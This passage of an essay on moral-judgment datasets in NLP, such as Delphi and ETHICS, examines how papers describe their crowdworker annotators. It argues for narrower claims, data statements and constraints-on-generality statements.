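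The Delphi team responded in the 2022 version, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, by distinguishing the descriptive claim "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescriptive claim "abandoning babies is bad" and asking readers to interpret Delphi's answers as descriptive. The team notes that the World Values Survey has reported moral opinions country by country since 1981 without endorsing them. The team also opposes using Delphi to make real decisions.

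On conflicting judgments, the team replies that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, though it concedes that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way. It compares averaging moral judgments to averaging guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. The team takes no position on whether moral truths exist, but says that averaging many judgments may approach them if they do, and otherwise gives a first sketch of the morality that people have constructed.

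The Delphi team's reply succeeds against the strongest form of the criticism, that any model predicting moral judgments must be prescriptive. A system can report moral opinion without endorsing it. But the World Values Survey gives a country, a year and a percentage with each opinion, while Delphi answered "It's wrong". The team could have matched the output to its descriptive interpretation by having Delphi answer "Most US crowdworkers would call this wrong". The team also admits to using "prescriptive top-down constraints" when it evaluates Delphi. Its examples include the majority vote behind the test answers, which makes the majority's opinion a standard Delphi is judged against.

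Rawls's 1951 procedure admitted only competent judges, and only the judgments they made under good conditions, but the Delphi team presents it as gathering opinions from "a wide variety of people". A Mechanical Turk qualification test does not select people for the traits Rawls listed, so his procedure doesn't justify relying on the crowd's judgments.

The abstract of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. "US participants" is still broader than the Mechanical Turk workers and Reddit users behind the data, but naming the country lets a reader in Delhi see that the answers may not reflect opinion there.

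### What papers report about their annotators

Readers can correct a broad claim only if the paper describes its annotators somewhere. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often natural language processing (NLP) papers do this. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. On a sample of 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

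| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The high figures overstate how much papers disclose about their annotators. A paper counts as reporting recruitment if it just says "crowdworkers", without naming a country. The expertise figure includes every task that the model classed as needing no special knowledge, about 40% of the total. By the study's counts, papers described annotators' expertise for only 47% of tasks and omitted the number of annotators for 37%.

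Kunilovskaya and colleagues conclude that demographics are "substantially underreported". None of the 72 hand-coded tasks came with information about annotators' politics, and very few gave their country of origin. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias report demographics somewhat more often, but fewer than 35% of them mention whether annotators were native speakers. Several of the moral datasets described earlier do better. Reporting rates across the whole field may be even lower, because the study's search terms favoured papers that emphasise human annotation.

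Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported less about the people involved when those people were rating a model's output than when they were building a dataset. A paper that introduces a moral dataset may describe its annotators fully, while a later paper that uses new workers to check a model's moral answers calls them only "human evaluators".

### Four defences of the broad wording

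Putting caveats in the limitations section keeps titles short, but it informs only the readers who get that far. Many read only the abstract, and the food item shows that a caveat can disappear even when a team of specialists reuses the data. A limitations section works best when it adds detail to the main claim. If the title refers to human values and the appendix describes annotators from three Western countries, the appendix contradicts the title.

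Another defence is that the items are uncontroversial, so it hardly matters who labels them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "focusing on uncontroversial topics is enough" to make their examples generally unambiguous. The 93.9% match with Indian workers gives this some support. But an item that seems uncontroversial to American writers and annotators, such as "I drank a beer with dinner", can get the opposite verdict elsewhere. The defence is sound for items that a second population has also judged, but for the rest it assumes that other populations would agree, which the researchers need to show.

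For benchmark users who only want to rank models, a few doubtful labels do no harm if the gap between the models is large enough. If another population would reverse a share *f* of the labels, each model's score changes by at most *f*, so the gap between two models changes by at most 2*f*. On the ETHICS commonsense test, GPT-3 scored 73.3% and RoBERTa-large, a smaller model trained on the data, scored 90.4%. Even if 6.1% of the labels were reversed, the 17-point gap would shrink by at most 12.2 points and the order would stay the same.

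Scores are now much closer together. The three leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested were within three points of one another on commonsense items. Reversing 1.5% of the labels would close a three-point gap if only the leading model had matched those labels. This defence also gives up the broad claim that the ranking measures models' grasp of human values. It supports only a ranking by agreement with some crowdworkers, which is still useful.

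The most ambitious defence is that basic morality is the same everywhere, so any competent sample will do. There is evidence for this. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, the society regarded the behaviour as good.

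But these are general values, while a dataset labels particular acts. Two societies may both respect property and disagree about whether a hungry traveller may pick fruit from someone else's tree. They may also rank the values differently, so one expects an official to find a cousin a job and the other calls it corruption. A dataset maker who relies on universality should cite cross-cultural evidence for the kind of act in question, because labels from three countries can't provide it.

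### One claim rewritten three ways

Suppose a team collects labels as ETHICS did for its short items and finds that its model matches 90% of them. The abstract reads, "Our model agrees with human moral judgment 90% of the time." This sentence doesn't specify whose judgment the model agrees with or whether agreeing with that judgment is the same as being right.

A descriptive version would be, "On 90% of short everyday scenarios, our model gave the majority verdict of small panels of English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain in spring 2020." The team should add that it kept only scenarios on which at least four of five workers agreed. The data support this version, but to replace the workers with "American adults", the team would need evidence that the two groups judge these scenarios alike.

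The conventionalist version is about norms: "On 90% of scenarios set in the United States, our model correctly identified whether the everyday norms of English-speaking American communities forbid the act." This requires scenarios set in a specified place and annotators who know its norms. The team would probably have to collect new labels, since the existing ones mix three countries and don't separate workers' own views from their reports of what others expect.

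On the evidential reading, the workers' labels are evidence for a claim about which verdicts are right, rather than the subject of the claim. The team could write, "On 90% of scenarios, our model gave the verdict that is probably right, if Mechanical Turk workers in these three countries are reliable judges of everyday conduct." The sentence should include the condition because the claim depends on it, and the team should give its reasons for believing it.

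The three versions also describe the remaining 10% differently. Depending on the version, the model has mispredicted some workers' opinions, misidentified a community's norms, or probably made a moral mistake. If an abstract just calls these cases "errors", readers can interpret the word in any of the three ways.

### Data statements and constraints on generality

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement. It describes why the makers chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, who wrote them and who annotated them. The full statement stays with the dataset. A short form of 60 to 100 words goes into every paper that uses the data, including papers by other teams, and this is the part that would have helped with Delphi. For the short ETHICS items it might read:

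The dataset consists of English scenarios of one or two sentences, written in spring 2020 by Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Five other workers judged each scenario, and it was kept only if at least four agreed. The label "not wrong" means "not clearly wrong". The workers' age, religion and politics were not recorded. Workers in India have relabelled the test items, with some disagreement.

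A data statement describes the people who took part but makes no claim about anyone else. *Constraints on Generality* (2017), by Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay, proposes that researchers state which people, materials, procedures and times they expect a finding to hold for, and why. A dataset maker might write, "We expect these majorities to hold among American adults for theft, cruelty and deceit. We have no grounds for extending them to alcohol, sex or religious duties, or to other countries." Other researchers can then test the claim. It would be wrong if a survey of American adults reversed the labels on theft, but not if a survey in Indonesia did.

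Research on generics suggests that reviewers may see narrower claims as less important. If only one team adds a statement limiting its claims, it could therefore lose out to a team that writes "humans". Simons and co-authors proposed that all empirical papers include the statement, which would remove that disadvantage.

Asking researchers to fill in a form may not change much by itself. In 2022, a leading NLP association introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting afterwards, although reporting had been improving for years and continued to improve more slowly. ETHICS already came with a completed dataset questionnaire, which contains the caveat about Western countries.

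Storing a caveat with each label makes it harder to lose. A data file could have columns for the annotators' country, the date, the exact question and the number of votes on each side. A team that merged five datasets would merge these columns too, and the entry for "I used the food with permission" would still show that the workers were asked whether the act was clearly wrong.
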